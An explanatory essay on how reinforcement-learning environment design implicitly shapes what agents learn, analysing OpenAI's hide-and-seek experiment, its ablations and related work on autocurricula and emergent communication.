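# Environment design as an implicit specification of what agents learn to do

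## What is an autocurriculum, and what does its designer choose?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent trains in an environment, which consists of the world it perceives, the actions it can take, the rules by which that world changes, and the reward. Designers state the task through the reward, but their design of the rest of the environment also limits and directs what the agent learns. The term *implicit specification* refers to this additional constraint.

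In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The agents learned to use boxes and ramps as tools, although no part of the reward was for using tools. The question of whether the designers still specified this behavior, by putting boxes and ramps within reach, also matters outside games. Some plans for safe AI rely on many separate AI services that each perform a stated task and stay within a limited scope. Such plans are harder to defend if training can produce skills that nobody listed.

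### Learning from reward

Training runs in episodes, each a single round of the task from start to finish. At every step of an episode the agent receives an observation and picks an action, the world changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. An untrained policy acts more or less at random. Over a great many episodes the learning algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than usual and lowers the probability of actions that led to less. The quantity it tries to increase is the expected value of

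r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

where r₀ is the reward at the start, r_T the reward at the last step, and γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away weighs about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. The sum has no term for how the agent earns its rewards. Any two behaviours that yield the same total are equally good.

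Bowen Baker and six co-authors reported the hide-and-seek experiment in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). An appendix to the paper mathematically defines the parts of an environment with several agents. A game of five-a-side football has the same parts.

| Part | What it is | In five-a-side football |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything true of the world at one moment | Where the ball and all ten players are, how fast they are moving, the score |
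| Observation | The portion of the state that reaches one agent | What a winger sees without turning her head |
| Actions | The moves open to an agent | Running and kicking for everyone, handling the ball for the goalkeeper |
| Transition function | The rule, sometimes with an element of chance, that turns the present state and everyone's actions into the next state | How far a kicked ball rolls on wet grass |
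| Reward | The number an agent receives at each step | Plus one for a goal scored, minus one for a goal conceded |
| Horizon | The number of steps in an episode | The time until the final whistle |
| Starting distribution | The situations in which an episode can begin, and how likely each is | Positions at kick-off, the coin toss for ends, the weather |
| Other agents | How many there are and how they behave | Four team-mates and five opponents, who may be children or professionals |

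Someone has to make the choice in every row before training starts, even if only by accepting a default. The choices also affect one another. If the rules let every player handle the ball, teams would soon pass by hand, even though a goal would still be worth one point and nobody would have added a reward for throwing. The rule change gives players a new affordance, which is something the environment lets an agent do with an object or a tool, and the existing reward for goals makes it worth using.

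### The second player

Unlike the rest of an environment, other agents may also be learning. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind built a research programme on this fact in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They began with a bottleneck they call the "problem problem". An agent becomes only as clever as its environment requires, so cleverer agents need more and richer environments, which people have to make by hand, much as they design video games.

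Their illustration is a lone player who puts black stones on a 19 by 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge. Once a learner has found that solution, it has nothing left to learn from the game. If a white player on the same grid places a stone after each black one, white's stones and territory get in the way of black's expansion. Each player then has to keep finding answers to the other's play, and the result is Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

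An autocurriculum is a sequence of tasks that learning agents create for each other by adapting to one another. In an ordinary machine learning curriculum, a researcher arranges the tasks to make a hard skill learnable. Leibo and colleagues define a "challenge" in an autocurriculum as a change in how much one policy is worth relative to others. In Go, for example, if white learns to invade the corners, a black policy that used to win begins to lose, though black's play has not changed. Black's training algorithm still follows reward, but the rewards have shifted, so it now leads black into positions that black had never reached. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", since the agent finds new behaviour without setting aside time to experiment. At each stage, an agent must learn both a strategy that answers its opponent and how to carry out that strategy through a long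 sequence of elementary moves.

The simplest way to get an autocurriculum is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent is never far too strong or too weak, and the agent learns to exploit its own errors, which pushes it to correct them. The backgammon program TD-Gammon worked this way in the 1990s, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later did so in chess, shogi and Go. Researchers have since applied the method to language models. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play in synthetic executable environments, cites two 2025 projects that used self-play to improve reasoning. Spiral did this with zero-sum games, and Spice with collections of text.

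An autocurriculum can also arise without competition. When several agents draw on one fishery or pasture, each gains by taking more, and together they ruin it. Leibo and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which some agents learned to punish those who took too much. Punishment solves the problem of over-use but creates another, because it lowers the punisher's own reward and each agent does better if another does it. The number of agents can matter too. In a method called Malthusian reinforcement learning, successful groups grow, the larger population competes for limited resources, and the crowding pushes agents out of solutions that had worked well enough.

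An autocurriculum does not guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, if a learner favours rock, its opponent shifts to paper, the learner responds with scissors, the opponent returns to rock, and the two can cycle forever. Self-play can cycle in the same way in richer games if a policy forgets how to beat its ancestors, so practitioners usually keep a large and varied stock of old versions as opponents. In games with few strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect play to approach a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Go and chess have a huge though finite number of strategies, and self-play does seem to keep producing new ideas in them. Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will in general supply enough variety to solve the "problem problem", and answer "Perhaps not". They suspect that humans escaped the cycles because of an exceptionally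 long cultural memory.

Leibo and colleagues also write that such curricula may emerge "without any need for environmental engineering". This is fair about the order of the lessons, since nobody scripts the sequence in which Go players discover their openings. It is less convincing about the setting, because someone chose to add the white player to the grid, have the players alternate on one shared board, and let white's stones obstruct black's. If white had a separate board and the same instructions, each learner would simply line an edge with stones. Adding a player produces a curriculum only if the designer's rules let one player's moves change the value of the other's.

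Later methods explicitly choose the opponent. MAESTRO, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes, selects a map and a co-player together for the agent in training. It looks for the pair with the highest regret, meaning the largest estimated gap between the agent's score and the best attainable one. Selecting them separately could miss that pair, because the map with the highest average regret and the co-player with the highest average regret need not form it. Other researchers now have language models propose the tasks, though people may still have to do much of the work. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) criticises a 2025 method in which somebody must identify a set of skills by hand before learning begins. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) raises the prospect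 of unbounded innovation from autocurricula but names two limits, the agents' capacity to learn and the space of strategies in the environment, and the designer influences both.

### Who asked for the skills?

Here, a behaviour is emergent if it appears during training without being specified by any reward term or instruction. OpenAI presented the tool use in hide-and-seek as emergent. In its announcement, the company stressed that the agents had no explicit incentive to interact with objects, and added that some of their strategies were ones "we did not know our environment supported".

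The opposite view is that the designers effectively asked for the ramps to be used by supplying them, along with an action for grabbing them and a reward that depends on who can see whom. In the same way, a parent who leaves a child alone with a chair and biscuits on a high shelf is effectively asking the child to climb.

People had this argument long before they trained agents to play hide-and-seek. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it. He concluded, in a passage that *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) quotes, that it is strange to say a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) went further and rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it.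 He cited programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat their programmer, sometimes with tactics the programmer had not foreseen. Wiener granted that such a program considered only a rigid stock of factors when judging a position, but he still thought it showed originality in how it weighted them.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the journal *Science* a few months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, barring malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that wasn't put in (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer set.

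Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener's is mostly about what people know of it and when. Wiener conceded that, "sooner or later", we may be able to comprehend the behaviour of any machine we can build. But he worried that we might understand it only long after the machine had finished its task, too late to be useful. The two claims are compatible. In much of the dispute over emergent skills, too, one side denies something that the other never asserted.

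### Four senses of "specified"

To say that designers specified a behaviour can mean at least four things:

- The behaviour is *fixed*: it follows from the environment, the learning algorithm and the random seed, whether or not anyone knows it. (The seed is the number that starts a computer's generator of random numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence.)
- Someone *foresaw* it, in that they predicted it before training. A weaker version is that it was *foreseeable*, so that someone could have predicted it at reasonable cost without running the training.
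- The designers *intended* it, which is to say they wanted it.
- The behaviour is *confined* to a limited range. The environment rules out everything beyond that range and leaves open which of the behaviours inside it will appear.

Langton's ant is a very small program that shows the difference between the rules a designer writes and the behaviour they produce. A simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells steps forward one cell and checks that cell's colour. If the cell is black, the ant paints it white and turns left. If it is white, the ant paints it black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, these rules alone produce a "highway", a repeating strip of constant width that extends in one direction without end.

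The rules leave nothing to chance, so the same starting grid produces the same highway on every run. The ant is also limited to turning cells black or white. But neither rule describes a highway or was designed to produce one, and people who knew both rules did not foresee it. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère use the ant to illustrate their test for emergence. An artificial system passes if an observer who fully understands its rules still finds its large-scale behaviour surprising.

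Under Ronald and colleagues' test, whether a behaviour is emergent depends on how easily an observer can foresee it. Simulated birds that follow three simple steering rules gather into lifelike flocks, and in 1987 this counted as a clear case of emergence. Ronald and colleagues suggest that it may no longer pass, since computer graphics has made the technique familiar. The same rules still produce the same flocking, but people can now foresee it more easily. They judge that a robot that avoids obstacles and seeks walls also fails the test, because anyone who knows about these two behaviours can readily work out that it will follow walls.

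Foreseeing a behaviour is also different from wanting it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it makes far more bottles than anyone will buy. Anyone who thought briefly about the instruction could have predicted the surplus, but the owner did not intend it, even though the factory did nothing except make bottles.

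## What was written into the hide-and-seek world before training began?

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes a game between hiders, who score by staying out of sight, and seekers, who score by keeping a hider in view. Hide-and-seek doesn't require movable objects, but OpenAI gave its agents many of them, along with rules for handling them. Five of the six strategies the agents learned depend on those objects and rules.

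### Objects, moves and senses

Every episode begins with a newly generated layout and pits one to three hiders against one to three seekers. The layout contains three to nine boxes, at least three of them elongated, and two ramps, among randomly placed walls and rooms that nobody can move. Because the layout changes each time, an agent gains little by memorising one good hiding place and has to learn something that works wherever the objects are. The elongated boxes matter for building because closing off a patch of open floor takes at least three long, straight pieces, though two may be enough against a wall and one in a corner.

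The game runs in a physics simulator, a program that computes how solid bodies move and collide. The simulator keeps agents from walking through walls or occupying the same space, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Boxes block the view and are too high to climb without a ramp.

An agent has three kinds of action. Moving applies a force to the agent's own body. Grabbing holds the nearest object within reach at a fixed distance and angle from the agent until the agent lets go. Locking fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

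Grabbing and locking are both yes-or-no choices. A robot with a real hand would have to learn to hold a box before it could learn what boxes are good for, but the designers removed that step. They also added a lock that only the team that set it can open, which has no counterpart in the playground game or ordinary physics. If anyone could unlock anything, a hider would gain little by locking a ramp, because the first seeker to reach it could unlock it. OpenAI states that both hiders and seekers can lock objects and that the walls are immovable. Quanta Magazine says that only hiders can lock objects and that agents can push walls, but the designers' own description should take precedence on these points.

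Each agent perceives only what is in front of it and in its line of sight. It acts on its own observations and memory of the episode, and it has no action for sending messages to team-mates. The policy receives each box, ramp or player in view as a separate entry in a list, so the designers had already decided what counts as an object, and the agent does not have to pick objects out of an image. During training, the value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can still expect, also receives information about objects and players that the agent cannot see.

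The agents learned through Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps so that one misleading batch of experience does little harm. OpenAI had already used it, on the same training infrastructure, for OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and for Dactyl, a robotic hand. Nothing in the algorithm favours boxes or ramps, so whatever led the agents to use tools must have come from the world, how they perceived it, or the reward.

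### What a fort is worth

An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40% (96 steps), the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. Every seeker receives the opposite reward.

If the seekers have at least one hider in view for k of those 144 steps, then each hider's total for the episode, before discounting, is

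(144 − k) − k = 144 − 2k

If a fort hides everyone throughout, k is 0 and each hider gets +144. If the fort fails halfway and the seekers keep someone in view from then on, k is 72 and each hider's total is 0. Hiders in view from start to finish get −144. So each step out of sight is worth two points more than a step in view.

Suppose that hiders who merely run away are in view for 100 steps, which gives them −56. They then learn to push a box into a doorway, and the time in view drops to 40 steps. Their total becomes +64. The formula has no term for boxes, but moving one box has added 120 points by lowering k. (The step counts here are made up for illustration.)

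Because the reward arrives at every step, even a poor fort helps the hiders. A barrier that delays the seekers by ten steps raises each hider's total by 20, so the learning algorithm can reinforce clumsy building before the hiders learn to build well. Quanta Magazine describes the seekers as losing a point if they have found nobody by the end of the round, which would give a very different incentive. If the reward depended only on the end of the round, a fort that held for 140 steps and then fell would earn no more than no fort at all.

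The 96 unrewarded steps also favour building. During this preparation phase, a hider can move boxes without losing points, and no seeker can interfere. If it drags a box across the floor later, it may be in plain view, and every member of its team loses one point for each step it is seen.

The benefit of this early work comes late, so it depends on how heavily the algorithm discounts later rewards. The researchers set the discount factor γ at 0.998. If a hider puts a box in place at step 10, the first reward the box can affect arrives 86 steps later and counts for 0.998⁸⁶, or about 84% of its full value. With γ at 0.99, it would count for about 42%. Discounted to the first step of the episode, a fort that holds throughout earns about 103 points, and a fort that fails halfway earns about 7, because the good half comes first.

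All members of a team get the same reward. If two hiders sit in a perfect fort and a third stands outside in full view, all three get −1. A hider can therefore gain by letting a slower team-mate in or by helping to bring the last box. Likewise, if one seeker sees a hider over the wall, all the seekers earn the point.

The reward also includes a penalty of −10 for an agent that leaves an 18-by-18-metre square, as much as a hider loses in ten steps in view. OpenAI says this is "to confine agent behavior to a reasonable space". The designers used the reward to discourage this particular behaviour, but they added no such term for touching, moving, climbing or locking anything.

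An untrained agent doesn't know this arithmetic and has to discover the benefit by chance. Occasionally a box it has grabbed ends up between a hider and a seeker, and the extra reward reinforces the actions that put it there. *AutoDIME* (2022), a study of ways to generate training environments automatically, used a slightly modified version of the game with two hiders, two seekers, boxes and a ramp. It notes that skill discovery depends on such accidents, which are rarer in a larger world. In one training run, the hiders' reward first spiked when they began to barricade themselves with boxes. The run used a single random seed, so the timing may be specific to it, but the formula does predict the link between building and reward.

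By choosing the size of the floor and the number of boxes, designers therefore also influence which skills agents are likely to discover. If the floor were ten times as wide with the same few boxes, a fort would be just as useful, but an agent moving at random would rarely build even a small part of one.

### Six strategies in 458 million games

The agents first learned to run away and to chase, which requires no objects. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had begun to make shelters from boxes and the walls around them. The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to push a ramp up to a shelter, climb it and jump in.

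The hiders responded only 10 million episodes later. During the preparation phase, they dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area, locked them, and then built their fort. Quanta Magazine also shows a second solution, in which the hiders took the ramps into the fort. This speed is not very surprising, since the hiders could already drag objects before the seekers were free to move and now only had to drag a different one.

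The next change took far longer. After about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to ride on top of boxes, which the researchers named box surfing. The hiders eventually responded by locking the boxes in advance, a stage they reached at 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine.

These figures are approximate. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* puts ramp defence at about 110 million episodes in its account of the stages, but at 132.3 million for the default model in a comparison elsewhere. *Quanta* reports almost 390 million for box surfing.

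The table lists each strategy with the parts of the design that made it possible and the parts that rewarded it. As before, k is the number of rewarded steps in which a seeker sees at least one hider.

| Strategy, with episodes so far | Affordance | Physical rule | Reward path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing, from the start | Moving | Walls and boxes block the view | Hiders lower k by getting behind something, seekers raise it by following |
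| Fort building, about 25 million | Grabbing, moving and locking boxes | Boxes are solid and too high to climb unaided | Seekers cannot see in, so k falls towards 0 |
| Ramp use, about 100 million | Grabbing, moving and climbing ramps | A slope takes an agent up to the height of the wall | A seeker gets in and k rises again |
| Ramp defence, about 110 million | Moving and locking ramps | A locked object stays put, and seekers cannot undo a hider's lock | The fort holds and k falls |
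| Box surfing, about 380 million | Climbing a locked ramp, then grabbing a box from above | An agent can push itself while off the ground, and a box it holds moves with it | A seeker reaches the fort at wall height and k rises |
| Surf defence, about 458 million | Locking boxes | A locked box does not move, whatever force acts on it | Seekers have nothing to ride and k falls |

From the second row on, each strategy is useful because of the one before it. A ramp helps a seeker little until there is a wall worth crossing, and hiders gain nothing by moving ramps away until seekers use them. Only the opponents changed, while the objects, actions and scoring stayed the same throughout.

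### How a seeker rides a box

The hiders' defence against ramps had a gap. Locking a ramp at the edge of the play area kept the seekers from moving it to the fort, but they could still climb it where it stood.

The seekers learned to exploit this. A seeker drags an unlocked box to the locked ramp, climbs the ramp and gets onto the box. It then grabs the box it is standing on and moves towards the fort. The box slides along beneath the seeker until the seeker is close enough to see over the wall or drop inside.

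A person standing on a crate can't move it forward by walking, because her feet push the crate backwards as hard as it pushes her forwards. These forces cancel out, so she and the crate stay where they are. In the simulator, the movement action applies a force directly to the agent's body, even when the agent isn't touching the ground, and nothing receives an equal push in the opposite direction.

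Grabbing passes that force on to the box. An agent can grab any object that is close enough, and the rule does not distinguish a box beside the agent from a box underneath it. Once the agent holds the box, the two move together. If F is the force that the agent applies to itself, f the friction between box and floor, m the agent's mass and M the mass of the box, then their common acceleration a follows from

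(m + M)a = F − f

The box speeds up as long as the agent's force is greater than the friction. For the person on the crate, the force F would drop out of the equation, because her push on the crate cancels the crate's push on her.

Quanta Magazine correctly notes that nothing explicitly prohibited climbing on boxes, but it doesn't mention a more important omission. The designers did not make the movement force depend on contact with the floor, so it worked even in mid-air. If they had, agents could still have climbed boxes but could not have surfed on them. A seeker that climbed a box would only have gained a better view from one spot beside the ramp.

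Surf defence works because a locked box stays fixed under any force, but it takes a lot of time. A lone hider has 96 steps to reach and lock nine boxes, which leaves under 11 steps per box even if it builds nothing. Three hiders who divide the work have 32 steps per box. The team reward favours dividing the work because all the hiders lose if a seeker arrives on a single box they missed.

### Two readings of the table

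OpenAI attributes the six strategies to competition and "the simple dynamics of hide-and-seek". It also claims that the reward gave no incentive to use objects, and the last column of the table supports this. Every entry in that column concerns who can see whom, and none assigns a value to a box, a ramp or a lock. A hider who stood in a blind corner for the whole episode would earn the same 144 points as one who built a fort.

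The reply that the designers supplied each tool together with its use is based on the two middle columns. Boxes that block sight came with a lock to keep them in place, and boxes too high to climb came with ramps that reached high enough. OpenAI writes that the preparation phase gives hiders "a chance to run away or change their environment". Since the rules include this phase, building is hardly something the agents added to the game unprompted. The dynamics are also not all that simple if they include locks that only one team can open.

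Evidence from a simpler setting supports part of this reply. *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use* (2020) reports on a single agent that learned to reach for and drag things with three types of tool. With no opponent and no autocurriculum, the agent still developed several techniques, including hitting, throwing and wide sweeps, depending on the tool and the situation. The paper concludes that the type of affordance matters for which new behaviours emerge. But the agent used an L-shaped tool sometimes as if it were T-shaped and sometimes as if it were a straight stick. So a designer who provides a tool narrows what an agent will do with it, but doesn't always determine it.

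In hide-and-seek, the reply is most convincing for fort building and ramp use. A movable wall helps an agent avoid being seen, and a ramp in this world has little use except for climbing onto things. Someone who knew the objects, the actions and the reward could write the second and third rows of the table without much trouble, and the researchers did expect forts. The first row doesn't support the reply, since running and chasing use no tools and follow almost directly from the reward.

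Ramp defence is a more open case. The design made the ramps a threat to any fort, but it let hiders remove that threat in at least two ways, by locking the ramps at the edge or by taking them into the fort. Both keep k low, but seekers can still use a ramp locked at the edge to get onto a box, which they can't do with one sealed inside a fort. So the agents' solution helped determine what they could learn next, even though the designers had supplied both the problem and the tools.

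The reply is weakest for box surfing, if it means that the designers had already decided how the tool would be used. They supplied boxes as obstacles and building material, not as vehicles. Riding came from the combination of two general rules, one for movement and one for grabbing, and it surprised the researchers. The design still specified the behaviour in two of the senses set out earlier, because it followed from the rules and lay within the range of what they allowed. But the designers did not intend it, and they supplied none of the objects for that purpose. Surf defence is an intermediate case, because the hiders used the lock for its intended purpose, holding objects still, but against a threat that the designers had not planned.

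*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* acknowledges that the space of strategies in this world is "inherently bounded". This is compatible with everything OpenAI wrote about incentives, because the reward left open how the agents would hide or seek, while the objects and physics limited how they could. It is harder to tell from a table how tightly each rule limited them. The agents could not have built forts without movable objects or climbed onto boxes without ramps, but the effect of more open-ended choices, such as the number of agents or the random walls, can only be seen by changing them and training the agents again.

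## Which design choices decided what emerged?

The most direct test of implicit specification is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to see what depended on it. If random walls help to specify fort building, agents that train without them should build fewer or worse forts, or none. Researchers can also keep the environment fixed and change the learning algorithm. If a skill then disappears, the environment alone did not produce it.

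OpenAI's researchers ran ablations of both kinds on hide-and-seek. Others have run them in worlds built for conversation, trade and racing.

### Walls, teams and starting positions

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* trained agents in seven versions of the game with different amounts of random variation and counted how many of the six stages appeared in each.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
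|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

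Walls made the biggest difference. Without them, teams of one to three agents went through four stages instead of six, and single agents went through only two. In two of the one-against-one versions, hiders ran away and used a box as a moving shield. A shield keeps a hider out of sight for longer, but it gives the seeker no barrier to climb over and so little reason to learn to use ramps.

A likely explanation is that one box in a doorway can close off a room, while a fort on an open floor takes at least three boxes. The researchers note that tool use is hard to discover because only a very specific set of actions raises the reward. Without walls, even the simplest fort takes a longer run of lucky moves. Larger teams can share the work, which would explain why they got further than single hiders on the open floor.

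With walls, team size made no difference to the number of stages. Someone who varied it only in that version would wrongly conclude that it never matters. But team size did affect how well the last strategy worked. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, during the preparation phase than a lone hider did. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time.

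The researchers conclude that the autocurriculum is "fairly robust as long as we randomize the environment during training". The table supports a narrower claim. Fixing the number and shapes of the boxes eliminated no stages, and the researchers fixed the starting positions only in a version that was already down to two stages. Stages disappeared only when the researchers removed the walls, or shrank the teams after the walls were gone. Walls are building material as well as a source of variety, and none of the seven versions has walls that stay in the same place, so the table doesn't show whether the agents needed the building material or the variety.

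An earlier choice, the penalty for leaving the play area, also shaped what emerged. The first builds of the world had no boundary, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), so the hiders would always win. They could run forever and had no need to build a fort. The penalty ruled out this strategy, which would have made most of the later ones pointless.

### A ramp that hiders cannot lock

The researchers also built a simpler world, the quadrant environment, with one room in a corner. The room has one or two doors. The interior walls never move, but the doors do. Two boxes start inside the room, one ramp starts inside or outside it, and the seekers always start outside. Agents can lock boxes but not ramps.

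The agents went through four stages, from running and chasing to ramp defence. In the main game, hiders defended themselves by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. In the quadrant environment, they pulled the ramp into the room and then sealed the doors with boxes. In a recorded episode, one hider fetched the ramp while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its team-mate.

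Without the ability to lock ramps, the hiders still needed to keep them away from the seekers, and dragging them was enough. Whether the missing lock changed the skill or only its form depends on whether the skill is described as "locking ramps" or "keeping ramps away from seekers."

Box surfing did not appear in the quadrant environment, as one would expect because the only ramp is indoors. But this environment also has fewer boxes, fewer ramps and a fixed room, so the missing lock may not be the only reason.

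### Food that moves

Two other variants changed what hiders could earn. In the first, the researchers put five food pellets in the middle of the floor. A hider could eat only after the preparation phase, while every hider was out of sight and the food was close and visible. Each pellet could give the whole team an extra point per step.

Hiders learned to build their forts around the food, so the extra reward influenced where they built. The amount they ate fell as the seekers got better at chasing, rose as the hiders learned to build, levelled off when the seekers began to use ramps, and rose again once the hiders could defend against this.

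In the second variant, a pellet disappeared when a hider reached it and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. A small fort was no longer enough, because the next pellet might appear outside. To eat without interruption, three hiders with eight long boxes had to enclose the entire square.

They learned to do this after about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ samples of experience when the square's side was one sixth as long as the game area's. When it was one fifth as long, they needed about 4.5 × 10¹⁰ samples. When it was one quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

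The size of the food region decided whether large forts appeared at all, even though no object, action or reward changed between these runs. It is unclear whether enclosing the largest square was too difficult to discover or not worth the effort. A designer could easily treat the region's size as a minor setting.

### Paying for novelty

The researchers also kept similar objects and actions but replaced the hide-and-seek reward with one for novelty. In the simplest version, an agent receives

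0.1 / √N

for reaching a state, where N is the number of times that state has come up so far. The first visit pays 0.1 and the hundredth pays 0.01, so the agent earns more by going on to something new.

The agents moved boxes but built no recognisable shelters. OpenAI describes them as moving objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion". Because being seen carried no penalty, boxes that blocked sight were no more useful than any others. The agents could still have built forts as the hiders did, but they had no reason to under the new reward.

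What the agents did also depended on which measurements defined a state. They moved boxes most when a state included only the boxes' positions on the floor. Box movement fell substantially when the researchers added rotation and velocity, or used everything that the hide-and-seek agents observe, probably because almost every state was then new. The researchers divided each measurement into 30 intervals, which gives one box 900 possible positions. Adding its rotation as one more measurement raises this to 27,000 combinations, so an agent can collect its bonus for new states without doing much. A second method, random network distillation, rewards the agent when one neural network fails to predict another's output. With the agents' full observations, it did only slightly better than the first method.

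The researchers argue that novelty rewards require someone to pick out the interesting features of the world by hand, while self-play needs less supervision. This holds for the hide-and-seek reward, which has no term for boxes. But the designers of the self-play world also chose some of its features by hand, including the boundary and the walls. The comparison also varied more than the reward. Without a reward for hiding or seeking, the agents have no opponents to adapt to, and the researchers also confined the starting positions to a quarter of the floor.

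### What the learner contributed

The remaining ablations of hide-and-seek kept the environment the same and changed how the agents learned. One varied the batch size, the amount of experience used for each small update of the policy. The default batch held 64,000 ten-step stretches of play. With 32,000, agents reached ramp defence after about as many episodes as with the default. With 16,000 or 8,000, they never reached it within the episodes allowed. A smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of which actions helped, which can keep agents from learning from a rare discovery.

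Another ablation removed the value function's information about things the agent cannot see. With the same amount of compute, training then never got past ramp use. A finished agent doesn't use the value function to perceive or act, so the change made skills harder to learn without ruling any out. This is probably because, without that information, the value function gives a fort the same value whether or not a seeker with a ramp is approaching behind a wall.

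Other changes mostly affected how fast agents learned. Agents with separate policies still went through all six stages, but needed more experience than agents that shared one. A network that used attention to relate objects to each other needed fewer episodes than a simpler network, but each episode took more computation, so training was slightly slower overall. In the world itself, changing the minimum number of long boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, could drastically increase the experience needed.

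Agents trained with other methods have shown similar skills. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses subgame curriculum learning in a quadrant world with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The agents again went through four stages, including blocking the door with the box and using the ramp to enter the room.

*AgentGarten* (2026) departs further from OpenAI's 2019 design. One hider prepares the scene and then hands control to one seeker. The agents see the world as first-person images and start with general prior knowledge, while OpenAI's agents started with none. The *AgentGarten* agents quickly reached tool-use milestones like those of 2019, but the paper warns against treating the difference in speed as a direct measure of efficiency, because the two kinds of agent learn so differently.

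This result supports the view that boxes, ramps and a reward for hiding lead to the same few strategies. The evidence would be stronger if the agent had learned from scratch, because an agent with general knowledge may have already learned what people do with ramps.

### What three seeds can show

OpenAI's main result comes from three independent training runs with different random seeds. The seed affects the agents' initial policies, the layouts they encounter and the randomness in their actions. A strategy that appears in all three runs is less likely to be due to luck than one that appears in a single run, and more likely to come from something the runs had in common. But the runs shared both the environment and the learner, so comparing them cannot determine which of the two was responsible.

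Three runs are also very few. If a fraction p of all seeds would lead to all six stages, the chance that three out of three do so is p³. That chance is 12.5% when p is one half, and it drops to 5% only when p falls to about 0.37. Three successes are therefore compatible with a skill that fails to appear in six runs out of ten. By the same 5% standard, twenty successes out of twenty would rule out any p below about 0.86.

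The table gives one number of stages for each of the seven versions and doesn't show how much runs varied, so any single result could be bad luck. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to luck, because all three versions with walls reached six stages and none of the four without walls did. If the three best results were assigned to the seven versions at random, they would all go to the walled versions one time in 35.

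### A language with too many symbols

Researchers were asking similar questions about language before the hide-and-seek experiment. Several groups had reported that agents that needed to communicate developed languages people could interpret. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) asked which conditions made this happen.

In their game, one agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four options, for 64 possible objects. A second agent cannot see the object and has to find out two of these properties, such as colour and shape. It asks two questions and gets two answers, all in symbols that have no meaning at the start. If it then names both properties correctly, both agents receive +1. Otherwise, both receive −10.

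Kottur and colleagues wanted to know whether the language would be compositional, meaning that the agents could recombine separate symbols for separate properties. They trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. All three versions reached 100% accuracy on the training objects.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory | Accuracy on new objects | Language |
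|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | A code for each whole object |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | Answers that have meaning only as a pair |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | Separate symbols for properties and their values |

With 64 answer symbols, two answers could form 4,096 messages, far more than the 64 objects required. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a code for the object. Such a code is useless for an object that never appeared in training. Twelve answer symbols still allowed 144 messages, although the questioner needed to distinguish only 16 pairs of values.

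Four symbols give exactly 16 messages. Without memory, the answerer cannot tell the first question from the second, so it has to give each symbol the same meaning in both rounds. If a symbol means "blue" in reply to a question about colour, it means "blue" whenever that question comes up.

The reward was the same in all three versions, and the agents earned nearly all of it in training whichever language they developed. The reward gave them a reason to communicate, but their reason to prefer a compositional language came from the restrictions on vocabulary and memory. Kottur and colleagues introduced the smallest vocabulary and the loss of memory together, however, so their results do not show whether either alone would have been enough.

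### Getting farmers to trade

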